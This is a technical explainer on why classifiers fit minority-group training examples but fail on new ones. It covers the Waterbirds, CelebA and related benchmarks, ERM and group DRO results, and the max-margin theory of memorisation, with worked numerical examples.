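# Why classifiers fit minority training examples yet fail on new ones, and how held-out error finds those examples

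## Groups, spurious correlations and the benchmark datasets

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right label in the training data without being part of what the label means. The standard test case is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs that a classifier must sort into landbirds and waterbirds. Of its 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. The background therefore matches the type of bird in about 95% of the images, and a classifier that relies on it will do badly on a gull in a forest. A modern classifier can label all 56 training images of waterbirds on land correctly and still fail on new ones. When it is tested on photographs kept out of its training, its errors tend to be waterbirds on land, so the errors help find these images without anyone having to mark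 them by hand beforehand.

The correlation in Waterbirds is there on purpose. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, took an existing collection of bird photographs, cut each bird out of its surroundings and pasted it onto a new background. Seabirds and waterfowl (gulls, pelicans, mallards and so on) count as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, the land backgrounds bamboo and broadleaf forest. In the training set 95% of each kind of bird sits on the matching background. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the resulting counts:

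| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives the same four group sizes but lists the group names in the wrong order, so the 3,498 images seem to be waterbirds on water. The table above agrees with the other published counts, including those in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026).

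The *label* is the answer the classifier should give, here the kind of bird. The *spurious attribute* is the property that correlates with the label in the training data without determining it, here the background. Waves and bamboo are *spurious features*, while the bird's shape is a *core feature* because it is part of what makes something a waterbird. A *group* is the set of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. In the *majority groups*, landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, the background agrees with the bird. The *minority groups*, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, together hold 240 images, 5% of the training set.

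### What a background-only classifier would score

Suppose a classifier uses only the background, predicting "landbird" for land and "waterbird" for water. It correctly classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%, but its accuracy is 0% on both landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

Average accuracy hides this completely, so research on the problem reports *worst-group accuracy* as well:

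worst-group accuracy = the minimum, over all groups g, of the accuracy on g

For the background-only classifier that minimum is zero. A classifier that answers "landbird" every time also scores zero, with an average of 76.8%.

Average accuracy on Waterbirds depends on how the groups are weighted. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the background-only classifier gets exactly half the images right (2,897 of 5,794). To make the average reflect data like the training data, Sagawa and colleagues compute accuracy on each group separately and weight the groups by their share of the training set, which brings the figure back to 95%. Most later work does the same, so a reported average on Waterbirds is usually this weighted figure rather than the fraction of test images classified correctly.

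Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the test set because keeping the training proportions would have left only about 68 waterbirds on land, too few for a reliable measurement. They could do this because they made the images themselves. They also balanced the validation set, which they concede made it easier to choose good settings. With an ordinary dataset, the validation set would be as skewed as the training set.

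### What standard training minimises

Standard training goes by the name *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). It searches for the parameters θ, the adjustable numbers inside the model, that make the average loss over the N training examples as small as possible:

L(θ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th input, yᵢ is its label, and the loss ℓ measures how bad the model's answer is. Classifiers usually use *cross-entropy*, ℓ = −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The loss is 0.01 when p is 0.99, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

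This formula does not take groups into account. Each image has a weight of 1/4,795, so the 56 waterbirds on land together have 1.2% of the weight. A model that ignores the image and always assigns a 77% chance to "landbird" has an average loss of 0.54. A model that uses only the background, with probabilities that match the training counts (98% landbird on land, 85% waterbird on water), has an average loss of 0.17, more than two thirds lower.

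About 72% of the remaining loss then comes from the 240 minority images. Removing that loss still lowers the ERM objective, and a model with enough capacity will remove it. The objective falls whether the model learns about birds or fits details peculiar to those 240 photographs, and we can distinguish the two only by testing the model on new images.

Researchers therefore need *held-out data*, which are examples not used to fit the parameters. They use the validation set to choose settings, such as how long to train, and the test set to compute the final score. They can also hold out part of the training set.

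### Features, the last layer and limits on fitting

A neural network classifier has two parts that can be trained separately. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) writes the network as a feature extractor e followed by a last layer c. The feature extractor contains nearly all of the network and turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, its *features*. The last layer is linear, which means that it computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the features, sometimes plus a constant. A formula called the softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

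One feature might be large when the picture contains waves and another when it contains a hooked bill, though real features are seldom this clear-cut. The last layer's weights determine how much each feature contributes to the answer "waterbird". A network with a good bill feature can still misclassify gulls in forests if the weight on the wave feature is too large. Changing only the last layer is also a small job, since it has several orders of magnitude fewer parameters than the whole network and, with the features fixed, training it amounts to logistic regression.

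Researchers almost always start with a pretrained feature extractor. For Waterbirds, they normally use ResNet-50, an image network trained to classify photographs in ImageNet, a large general collection. For text, they use BERT, a language model trained on books and Wikipedia.

Networks of this kind are *overparameterised*, meaning they have enough capacity to fit every training example, including the awkward ones. *Regularisation* is any measure that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. A common one adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters and λ sets the penalty's strength. Under plain gradient descent, this penalty shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step, so it is also called *weight decay*. The default for ResNet-50 is λ = 0.0001. Sagawa and colleagues used λ = 1.0, ten thousand times the default, for strong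 regularisation on Waterbirds.

*Early stopping* limits training time instead. Sagawa and colleagues trained their ordinary Waterbirds models for 300 epochs, or passes through the training data, and their early-stopped ones for a single epoch. The term can also mean training for the full length, testing the model on the validation set after every epoch, and keeping the version with the best score, as many researchers do. If that score is worst-group accuracy, this second method requires a group label for each validation example.

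### Four other datasets

**CelebA** is a collection of celebrity photographs, and the task is to say whether the person has blond hair. The spurious attribute is gender, which the dataset records as male or female. Women make up 94% of the blond people in the dataset. Blond men are the smallest of the four groups, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

**MultiNLI** consists of pairs of sentences, and the classifier has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain a negation because of how crowdworkers produced the data, so Sagawa and colleagues use the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence as the spurious attribute. The three labels, each with or without a negation, make six groups. In the smallest group, which has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs, the second sentence contains a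 negation but follows from the first.

**CivilComments** contains online comments, each rated as toxic or not by at least ten crowdworkers. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for changes between training and test data, has 269,038 training comments and marks which of eight identities each one mentions (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White). Pairing each identity with each of the two labels gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. According to *Reweighted Mixup for Subpopulation Shift* (2023), the smallest group makes up 0.37% of the training data, or about 1,000 comments. In the test set, the smallest group is the 520 toxic comments that mention other religions.

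Some papers use a second version of CivilComments that merges the eight identities into one yes-or-no attribute, as LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) point out in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*. This version has four groups, and the smallest, toxic comments that mention no identity, has 12,731 training examples. The two versions are easy to mix up, but their worst-group accuracies are not comparable.

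**The chest X-ray task** is to predict whether a scan shows pneumonia. *Chroma-VAE* (2022) introduced this version, with roughly 20,000 training scans, about half from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and half from the CheXpert collection. About 90% of the NIH scans are negative and 90% of the CheXpert scans are positive, so marks left by a hospital's machine predict the diagnosis. The smallest group has 855 scans. Qiu and colleagues describe them in a caption as CheXpert scans with pneumonia, but given the 90% split, they must be CheXpert scans without it.

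This last task works much like Waterbirds. A classifier that used only the source of the scan would get about 91% of the training data right. In CelebA, by contrast, gender can't replace looking at the hair. LaBonte and colleagues report that 24% of the women in the training set are blond, against 2% of the men. The rule "women are blond, men are not" would therefore be right about only 55% of the images, while always answering "not blond" would be right about 85%. Gender can only help decide doubtful cases. The same is true of identity in CivilComments, where 16% of comments that mention an identity are toxic, against 8% of the others, so always answering "not toxic" beats any rule that uses identity alone. On these two datasets, a model's trouble with the smallest groups comes partly from the spurious attribute and partly from the rarity of blond hair or toxic comments.

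The word "minority" also fits CelebA poorly. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) counts both groups that go against the correlation as minorities, but one of them, women who are not blond, is the largest group in the training set, with 71,629 images. The term fits blond men much better, and they are the group that matters for worst-group accuracy.

Scores on small groups are noisy. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so one mistake changes the accuracy on that group by more than half a percentage point. At 80% accuracy, the standard error from the choice of test images is about three points, so a two-point lead on CelebA may well be luck. A score of 100% is also not always realistic. Waterbirds is known to contain some wrong labels, and *WILDS* warns that people may disagree more often about comments that mention certain identities, which would make those groups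 harder for any model.

All five datasets come with *group labels*, annotations that say which group each example belongs to, because somebody already knew what the spurious attribute was. Qiu and colleagues stress that this is unusual, since in most real problems nobody knows the misleading pattern in advance. Even when people do know it, annotation takes a lot of work. For a toxicity classifier, someone would have to go through every training comment and note every identity it mentions. Liu and colleagues therefore give their method no group labels for the training set and use labels on a much smaller validation set only to choose settings. Much of the later research makes the same compromise.

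## How large the gap is between training fit and held-out minority accuracy

The standard measurement of the gap comes from the paper that introduced Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, another on CelebA, and a BERT model on MultiNLI, all to convergence with ordinary settings. They then computed each group's accuracy on the training and test data.

| Dataset | Average test accuracy | Worst-group training accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
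|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 99.9% | 65.7% |

The CelebA network correctly classified at least 99.9% of the blond men in its training set but misclassified almost 60% of new ones, which is worse than random guessing.

A group's test error can be split into two parts:

test error on g = training error on g + generalisation gap on g

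For the worst group in Waterbirds, training error is 0.0% and test error is 40.0%, a gap of 40.0 points. Worst-group test error is 58.9% on CelebA and 34.3% on MultiNLI, and training error accounts for at most 0.1 points of each. Nearly all of the test error is generalisation gap, so a method that only lowers minority training error has almost no error left to reduce.

How much of the gap is specific to minorities varies across the three datasets. Averaged over all examples, accuracy drops from training to test by 2.7 points on Waterbirds, 5.2 on CelebA and 17.4 on MultiNLI. The ordinary difficulty of new examples therefore accounts for about half of the worst group's drop on MultiNLI, but hardly any of it on Waterbirds.

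### Group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues wanted to train for the worst group directly. Their method, *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), replaces the average loss over all examples with the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

L(θ) = max over groups g of (1/n_g) · Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ), summing over the examples i in g

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g. If the 56 waterbirds on land have the highest average loss, they alone determine the objective, no matter how many landbirds there are. The method needs a group label for every training example, but not for test examples.

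Jumping to the worst group at every step makes training unstable, so the algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and adjusts the weights gradually. At each step it

1. picks a group at random and draws an example from it,
2. multiplies that group's weight by exp(η·ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on the example and η a small step size,
3. rescales the weights so that they sum to one, and
4. updates the model's parameters on that example, in proportion to the group's weight.

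With η = 0.1, an example whose correct label the model gives a 1% probability has a loss of 4.6 and multiplies its group's weight by 1.58. An example with a loss of 0.01 multiplies the weight by 1.001.

Group DRO can do little in a network that can fit every training example, because a model with zero loss everywhere minimises both the average loss and the worst-group loss. Once the loss is near zero on every training example, the group weights barely change and the parameter updates are tiny. With default settings, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 41.1% on CelebA, the same as ERM's, and 66.4% on MultiNLI, compared with 65.7% for ERM.

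Waterbirds is an exception. Group DRO reached 76.9% there and ERM 60.0%, even though Sagawa and colleagues write that they found no improvement with default settings. The difference is too large for the choice of test images to explain. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, and the two methods weight the groups differently as the loss falls, so they can produce different models.

### What weight decay and early stopping changed

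Sagawa and colleagues then made it harder for the networks to fit the training data. They either raised the weight decay to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, or stopped training after one epoch (three instead of 20 for BERT). The table gives worst-group accuracy in each case.

| Setting | Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Waterbirds | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
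| Default | CelebA | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Default | MultiNLI | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| Strong weight decay | Waterbirds | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Strong weight decay | CelebA | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

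Under ERM, strong weight decay shrank the gap on Waterbirds from 40.0 points to 14.4, but the worst group still did much worse because its training error rose from zero to 64.3%. A model that can no longer fit every training example has to misclassify some, and misclassifying a few dozen minority images barely lowers average accuracy. Average test accuracy stayed at 95.7%. After a single epoch, worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, not far above the zero that a classifier using only the background would get. This is why some methods search for minority examples among the errors of a briefly trained model.

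Group DRO minimises the highest group loss, so it can't reach a low objective by leaving one group with a high loss. With regularisation, the gap between training and held-out accuracy stayed small, and good training accuracy on the worst group carried over to new examples. Average accuracy was at most about three points lower than with ERM under the same regularisation. On MultiNLI, only early stopping helped, and stronger weight decay left BERT's worst-group accuracy the same or lower.

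(Some of the early-stopped models score higher on test data than on training data. Possibly the training figure includes predictions from the start of the epoch, when the model had barely learned anything.)

Even the regularised group DRO model on Waterbirds had a gap of 15.4 points between training and held-out accuracy on its smallest group, against 1.0 on its largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group, so smaller groups received a larger increase. With C = 2, the best value on their validation set, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land, the smallest group, and 0.03 for landbirds on land, the largest. Worst-group test accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

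### Does a larger model make it worse?

Weight decay limits what a network can fit without changing its size. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied the size in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They upweighted the minority groups by dividing each example's loss by its group's share of the training data, so all four groups counted equally.

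"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" measured worst-group error in models of different sizes on two datasets. For CelebA, it used ten-layer ResNets with widths from 1 to 96. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% on the test set. As the networks got wider, training error fell to zero and worst-group test error rose above 60%. For Waterbirds, it fitted logistic regression to between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of the features of a fixed ResNet-18. The best model used 90 combinations and had a worst-group error of 17.7% in training and 26.6% on the test set. Among models with zero training error, the lowest worst-group test error was 42.4%. On both datasets, average test error fell as the models got larger.

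It would be easy to conclude that large models are bad for minorities, but the result depends on the upweighting. When the same researchers repeated the experiment with plain ERM, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds at every size, small models included. A small model trained with ERM can neglect the minority cheaply. With upweighting it can't, so it has to find a pattern that works for all four groups. A large model can satisfy the upweighted objective by memorising, and what size takes away is the benefit of upweighting. (Their explanation is that, of all the perfect fits, training favours one that memorises few examples.)

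Later work on plain ERM also found that increasing model size alone does little harm to worst-group accuracy. Pham, Chan and colleagues varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021), training them to convergence. Larger models did no worse on the worst group when trained from scratch, and larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, going from an 18-layer to a 152-layer ResNet cut worst-group error by about 18%. Size made no clear difference on CelebA.

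LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) are less optimistic in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*. They fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters, training each to completion. Larger models had higher worst-group accuracy if the classes were balanced in a way that suited the dataset. Such balancing doesn't require group labels. Among models that fit all their training data, the improvement was as large as 12 points. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as models grew.

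### Why ERM baselines disagree

Papers on Waterbirds report very different worst-group accuracy for what seems to be the same baseline, a ResNet-50 trained with ERM. Kumar reports 57.3%, Qiu and colleagues report 72.6%, and Sagawa and colleagues report both 60.0% and 63.7%.

Part of the spread is noise. The worst group has 642 test images, so at 60% accuracy the standard error from the choice of images is about 1.9 points, and variation between training runs adds to that. Kumar's figure comes from a single run, so differences like 57% versus 60%, or 60% versus 64%, don't mean much.

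The choice of training settings matters more. The 60.0% is for a model trained for a fixed 300 epochs. For the 63.7%, Sagawa and colleagues tried several strengths of weight decay and kept the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size, ran each five times, and chose the best epoch by the same measure. Their ERM baseline reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, compared with the usual 57% to 73%, and 79.7% on CelebA, compared with the 41.1%.

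Idrissi and colleagues' best Waterbirds settings used batches of about four images, whereas Sagawa and colleagues had used 128. On CelebA, all five of their best settings had a weight decay of 0.1. ERM scored only 37.8% with the same weight decay in the 2020 experiments, but Idrissi and colleagues used a learning rate roughly 40 times higher and picked the best epoch. Strong weight decay alone is evidently not enough to ruin minority accuracy under ERM.

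This search uses group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, ERM's worst-group accuracy, averaged over four datasets, fell by 15.6 points from 73.5%. When they kept the group labels but allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping, it fell by 9.4 points. A baseline of 85% is therefore a fair comparison for methods that also tune on group labels, but a poor guide to what ERM achieves when the groups are unknown. Tuning also did not remove the gap between training and test accuracy on the worst group, which Idrissi and colleagues found for every method and dataset, whatever the strength of regularisation.

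Even with group labels, a realistic validation set may have too few minority examples for this kind of tuning. Without its balanced backgrounds, the Waterbirds validation set would have about 14 waterbirds on land instead of 133, and one mistake would change the accuracy on that group by about seven percentage points. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) kept the validation data as skewed as the training data and found that the shortage of minority examples made tuning and the choice of model unreliable.

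Data augmentation (randomly altering the training images) may be another source of disagreement. Sagawa and colleagues used none. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022) reports 80.7% with augmentation and 63.7% without. But the 63.7% figure and its standard error both match the tuned result from 2020, so it was probably taken from there, and augmentation may not be the only difference between the two results.

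Kumar's model and the 2020 model have nearly the same average accuracy. With the usual weighting, Kumar's four group accuracies (99.7%, 77.8%, 57.3% and 93.6%) give 97.0%, compared with 97.3% for the 2020 model. Kumar's overall figure of 85.8% is much lower because it is unweighted.

### Newer and larger pretrained models

The gap persists in 2026 for the standard network. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) fine-tuned all of a ResNet-50 with ERM and got 51.6% on the worst group in Waterbirds and 39.6% in CelebA. Group DRO raised these to 73.8% and 47.0%. Their scores are lower than most, perhaps because they deliberately kept the training setup simple.

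Most available scores for newer models compare average and worst-group accuracy on test data, and don't measure how well the models fitted their minority training examples. The difference is still large in most cases. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) reports 90.8% average accuracy and 67.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for a small vision transformer, a type of image network that has replaced ResNets in many uses. Octadion and colleagues also trained only a last layer on top of four fixed networks, including CLIP, trained on images paired with captions, and DINOv2, trained on images without labels. After they excluded runs that fell below a minimum they had set, ERM's worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% across the two datasets.

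Better pretraining raises worst-group accuracy. In the 2022 augmentation study, two vision transformers pretrained without labels reached 82.5% and 84.7% on the worst group in Waterbirds. On MultiNLI, *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports much higher worst-group accuracy for DeBERTa-v3, a successor to BERT. But *AGRO* (2022) compared several pretrained models on the same dataset and found that better ones raised average and worst-group accuracy equally, so the gap between them stayed the same.

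Model size predicts accuracy on new examples less reliably. *$A^2$* (2026) tested DINOv2 models on Spawrious, a dataset of dog breeds whose backgrounds change between training and testing. On the harder of the dataset's two versions, accuracy on the changed backgrounds rose from 66.6% with 21 million parameters to 81.9% with 300 million, then fell to 79.7% with 1.1 billion.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) compares CLIP models fine-tuned on Waterbirds with and without minority examples. The model trained on the usual data, which includes a few minority images, scored 87.5% on average and 73.9% on the worst group. The model trained on a version in which every background matched its bird, leaving no minority examples, scored 18.7% on the worst group. Much of what the first model learned from the minority images therefore carried over to new birds, so memorisation alone can't explain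 how it fitted them.

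## Why the smallest-norm perfect fit memorises the minority

A network with enough capacity can fit the Waterbirds training set perfectly by recognising birds and memorising the few photographs in which the bird is hard to make out. It can also do so by recognising backgrounds and memorising the 240 minority images. Training error is zero either way, so it can't explain why standard training produces networks that rely so heavily on backgrounds.

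After their experiments on model size, Sagawa and colleagues analysed a linear model simple enough to work through by hand. In that model, training tends towards the perfect fit with the smallest weights, and every memorised example makes the weights larger. If the minority is small enough, memorising it increases the weights less than memorising all the examples on which the core feature is unclear.

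### A linear model that can memorise

Each example has a label y and a spurious attribute a, both equal to 1 or −1. In the n_maj majority examples a = y, and in the n_min minority examples a = −y. The input has three parts:

- x_core, a single number equal to y plus Gaussian noise of variance σ²_core
- x_spu, a single number equal to a plus Gaussian noise of variance σ²_spu
- x_noise, a list of N random numbers unrelated to y or a, scaled so that its squared length is about σ²_noise however large N is

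In Waterbirds, x_core would measure how much the bird looks like a waterbird, and x_spu how watery the background is. x_noise would represent accidental details of the photograph, such as the position of a twig.

The classifier computes a score w·x, a weighted sum of all these numbers, and uses the sign of the score as its prediction. The *margin* of an example is y(w·x), which is positive if the prediction is right and grows as the score moves further to the correct side.

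The noise features make memorisation possible. When N is large, independent random vectors are almost orthogonal, so adding a multiple of one training example's noise vector to the weights changes that example's score but barely affects the scores of other examples, including new ones. With N much larger than the number of training examples, the classifier could fit any labels this way. Sagawa and colleagues write the noise weights as a sum Σ αᵢ·x_noise,ᵢ over the training examples and call example i memorised if the size of αᵢ exceeds a threshold.

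### Why training tends towards the smallest norm

For two classes, cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. Suppose some w already classifies every training example correctly. Doubling w doubles every margin and lowers every loss, so no finite w minimises the loss, and under gradient descent the weights grow forever. Predictions depend only on the direction of w, however, and the direction settles down. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that from any starting point, with small enough steps, it converges to the *maximum-margin* direction:

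the w of length 1 for which the smallest margin, minᵢ yᵢ(w·xᵢ), is as large as possible

This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. For a large margin m, an example's loss and its contribution to the gradient are both close to e^(−m). If two examples have margins of 1 and 2, the one closer to the boundary contributes about 2.7 times as much to the gradient. Once the weights have grown tenfold, the margins are 10 and 20, and the closer example contributes about 22,000 times as much. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary, the *support vectors*, noticeably affect the direction of the weights.

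Maximising the margin is the same as minimising the norm (the length of w). If a w of length 1 has a smallest margin of γ, then w/γ has a smallest margin of 1 and a length of 1/γ. So the same direction solves this problem:

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Sagawa and colleagues call any w that meets these constraints a *separator*. Training tends towards the smallest-norm separator. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this to linear regression, where minimum norm singles out one of the infinitely many perfect fits.

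### Why upweighting drops out

The constraints above contain no example weights, so weighting makes no difference to the limit. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) give the simplest argument for this in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* Giving an example a weight of three is the same as listing it three times, and repeating a constraint doesn't change the solution.

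Weighting an example has less effect as its margin m grows, because the loss has an exponential tail. Since c·e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log c)), a weight of c is equivalent to lowering the example's margin by log c. To balance the groups in Waterbirds, each waterbird on land would need about 62 times the weight of a landbird on land, which is equivalent to lowering its margin by log 62, or about 4.1. That shift is large when margins are around 5 but negligible when they are around 500.

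Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already found that weights made a difference early in the training of deep networks, and that the difference shrank over later epochs as long as the network could separate the training data. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved for linear models that when the data can be separated, weights change how fast training converges but not the solution it converges to. If the data can't be separated, the weights do change the solution, which fits the finding that upweighting helped small networks and not large ones.

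Varying the example weights during training, as group DRO does, does not solve the problem. According to *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022), if a linear model's training error goes to zero and the direction of its parameter vector converges, that direction is still the maximum-margin one. Similarly, in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) found that weighted and unweighted training of a simplified network with squared loss reached the same solution, but weighted training learned the rare classes sooner.

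Wang and colleagues attribute the fading effect of weights to the loss's exponential tail, and propose a loss that decreases like 1/m^α. A weight of c then has the same effect as dividing the margin by c^(1/α), and this relative effect stays the same as margins grow. The limiting direction minimises Σ cᵢ/mᵢ^α, so it depends on the weights. In neural network experiments on CelebA and an imbalanced image dataset, the new loss beat reweighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy.

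### What each feature costs

Sagawa and colleagues compare two extreme kinds of separator, one that ignores the core feature and one that ignores the spurious feature. Each needs noise weights to fit the examples that the feature it uses would misclassify.

**Proposition 1.** If the spurious feature has very little noise, there is a separator that ignores the core feature and satisfies

‖w‖² ≤ γ₁² + γ₂·n_min/σ²_noise

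for constants γ₁ and γ₂. The proof constructs it. With little noise, x_spu lies within 0.2 of a for every training example. A spurious weight of 1.3125 then gives each majority example a margin of at least 0.8 × 1.3125 = 1.05, so it needs no memorising. On a minority example the same weight can push the margin down to −1.575. The example's own noise vector has to make up the difference of about 2.6, which adds about 2.6²/σ²_noise to the squared norm. The total therefore grows with the number of minority examples and not with the size of the majority. (The paper's value for γ₂ seems to have lost a square along the way, but the argument doesn't depend on it.)

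**Proposition 2.** If the core feature is noisy (σ²_core ≥ 1) and there are at least 100 minority examples, every separator that ignores the spurious feature satisfies

‖w‖² ≥ γ₃·n/σ²_noise

where n is the total number of training examples and γ₃ is another positive constant. With σ²_core = 1, x_core has the wrong sign for about 16% of examples, whatever their group. No positive weight on the core feature can fix those, and a negative weight would get even more examples wrong. A constant fraction of the whole training set therefore needs memorising.

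Both results hold with high probability once N is large enough. The norm of a fit that uses the spurious feature grows with n_min, while the norm of the alternative grows with n, so using the spurious feature gives the smaller norm when the majority is large enough.

### A worked example

Suppose 50 of 1,000 training examples are in the minority. Let the spurious feature have no noise, the core feature have noise of variance 1, and the noise vectors be exactly orthogonal with length 1. Raising one example's margin by r through memorisation then adds r² to the squared norm.

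Suppose first that the classifier uses only the spurious feature, with weight b. Majority examples have a margin of b and need another 1 − b, while minority examples have a margin of −b and need another 1 + b. The squared norm is

b² + 950(1 − b)² + 50(1 + b)²

At b = 1, the majority needs no memorising, and the total squared norm is 1 + 0 + 200 = 201. Setting the derivative to zero gives a minimum of about 191 at b = 900/1,001, or about 0.90. About 180 of the 191 comes from memorising the minority. In general, the minimum is n − (n_maj − n_min)²/(n + 1).

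Now suppose it uses only the core feature, with weight c. Let z = y·x_core, which is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1 in every group. An example has a margin of cz and needs another 1 − cz if that is positive. On average over random training sets, the squared norm is

c² + 1,000 · E[max(0, 1 − cz)²]

The quantity 1 − cz is normal with mean 1 − c and standard deviation c, so the expectation equals

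((1 − c)² + c²)·Φ((1 − c)/c) + (1 − c)·c·φ((1 − c)/c)

where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. The minimum lies near c = 0.67, where the expectation is 0.462 and the total about 463. At that weight, 69% of the examples have a margin below 1 and need at least some memorisation.

Using the background therefore carries less than half the norm penalty of using the bird. If 150 of the 1,000 examples are in the minority, the penalty is about 510 for using the background alone and still 463 for using the bird, so the order reverses. The two penalties are equal at about 133 minority examples.

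The actual smallest-norm separator can use both features, and it is cheaper than either extreme:

| Minority examples | Spurious feature only | Core feature only | Both features | Error on new minority examples, both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 191 | 463 | 138 | 79% |
| 150 | 510 | 463 | 290 | 47% |

With 50 minority examples, the smallest-norm mixture has b ≈ 0.83 and c ≈ 0.46. Memorised noise doesn't help classify a new minority example, so the classifier is right only if cz > b, which means z > 1.8. It misclassifies 79% of new minority examples, despite zero training error, but only about 0.3% of new majority examples.

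With 150 minority examples, which is past the break-even point, a perfect fit using the core feature alone has a smaller norm than one using the spurious feature alone. The problem is smaller than it was before that point, but the smallest-norm mixture still relies on the background enough to get 47% of new minority examples wrong, compared with 16% for a classifier that used only the core feature.

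Upweighting the minority leaves every number in the table unchanged, because it is equivalent to adding copies of the same photographs. A model that memorises a photograph's accidental details also fits every copy of it, whereas it would have to memorise each new photograph separately.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) found that the norm a classifier needs to fit real images without the spurious feature also grew with the number of examples, both in MNIST (handwritten digits) and in CIFAR10 (small photographs). The paper proves that the maximum-margin classifier must put substantial weight on the spurious feature if fitting the minority takes a much smaller norm than fitting the whole training set. If the two norms are nearly equal, that weight must be small.

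### Theorem 1

The main theorem of Sagawa and colleagues covers all separators, including mixtures. It assumes that

- the majority makes up at least 1 − 1/2,001 of the training data,
- σ²_core ≥ 1,
- σ²_spu ≤ 1/(16·log(100·n_maj)),
- σ²_noise ≤ n_maj/600², and
- n_min ≥ 100.

For every large enough N, the maximum-margin classifier then has a worst-group test error of at least 2/3 with high probability, which is worse than guessing. The bound applies with or without upweighting, because that classifier is the limit in both cases.

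The proof first bounds the smallest norm by the norm of the separator from Proposition 1. A separator that memorised many majority examples would exceed that bound, so the smallest-norm separator can memorise at most one in 200 of them. The core feature is too noisy to fit the rest by itself, so the spurious feature must have a large weight. That weight pushes the scores of new minority examples towards the wrong class.

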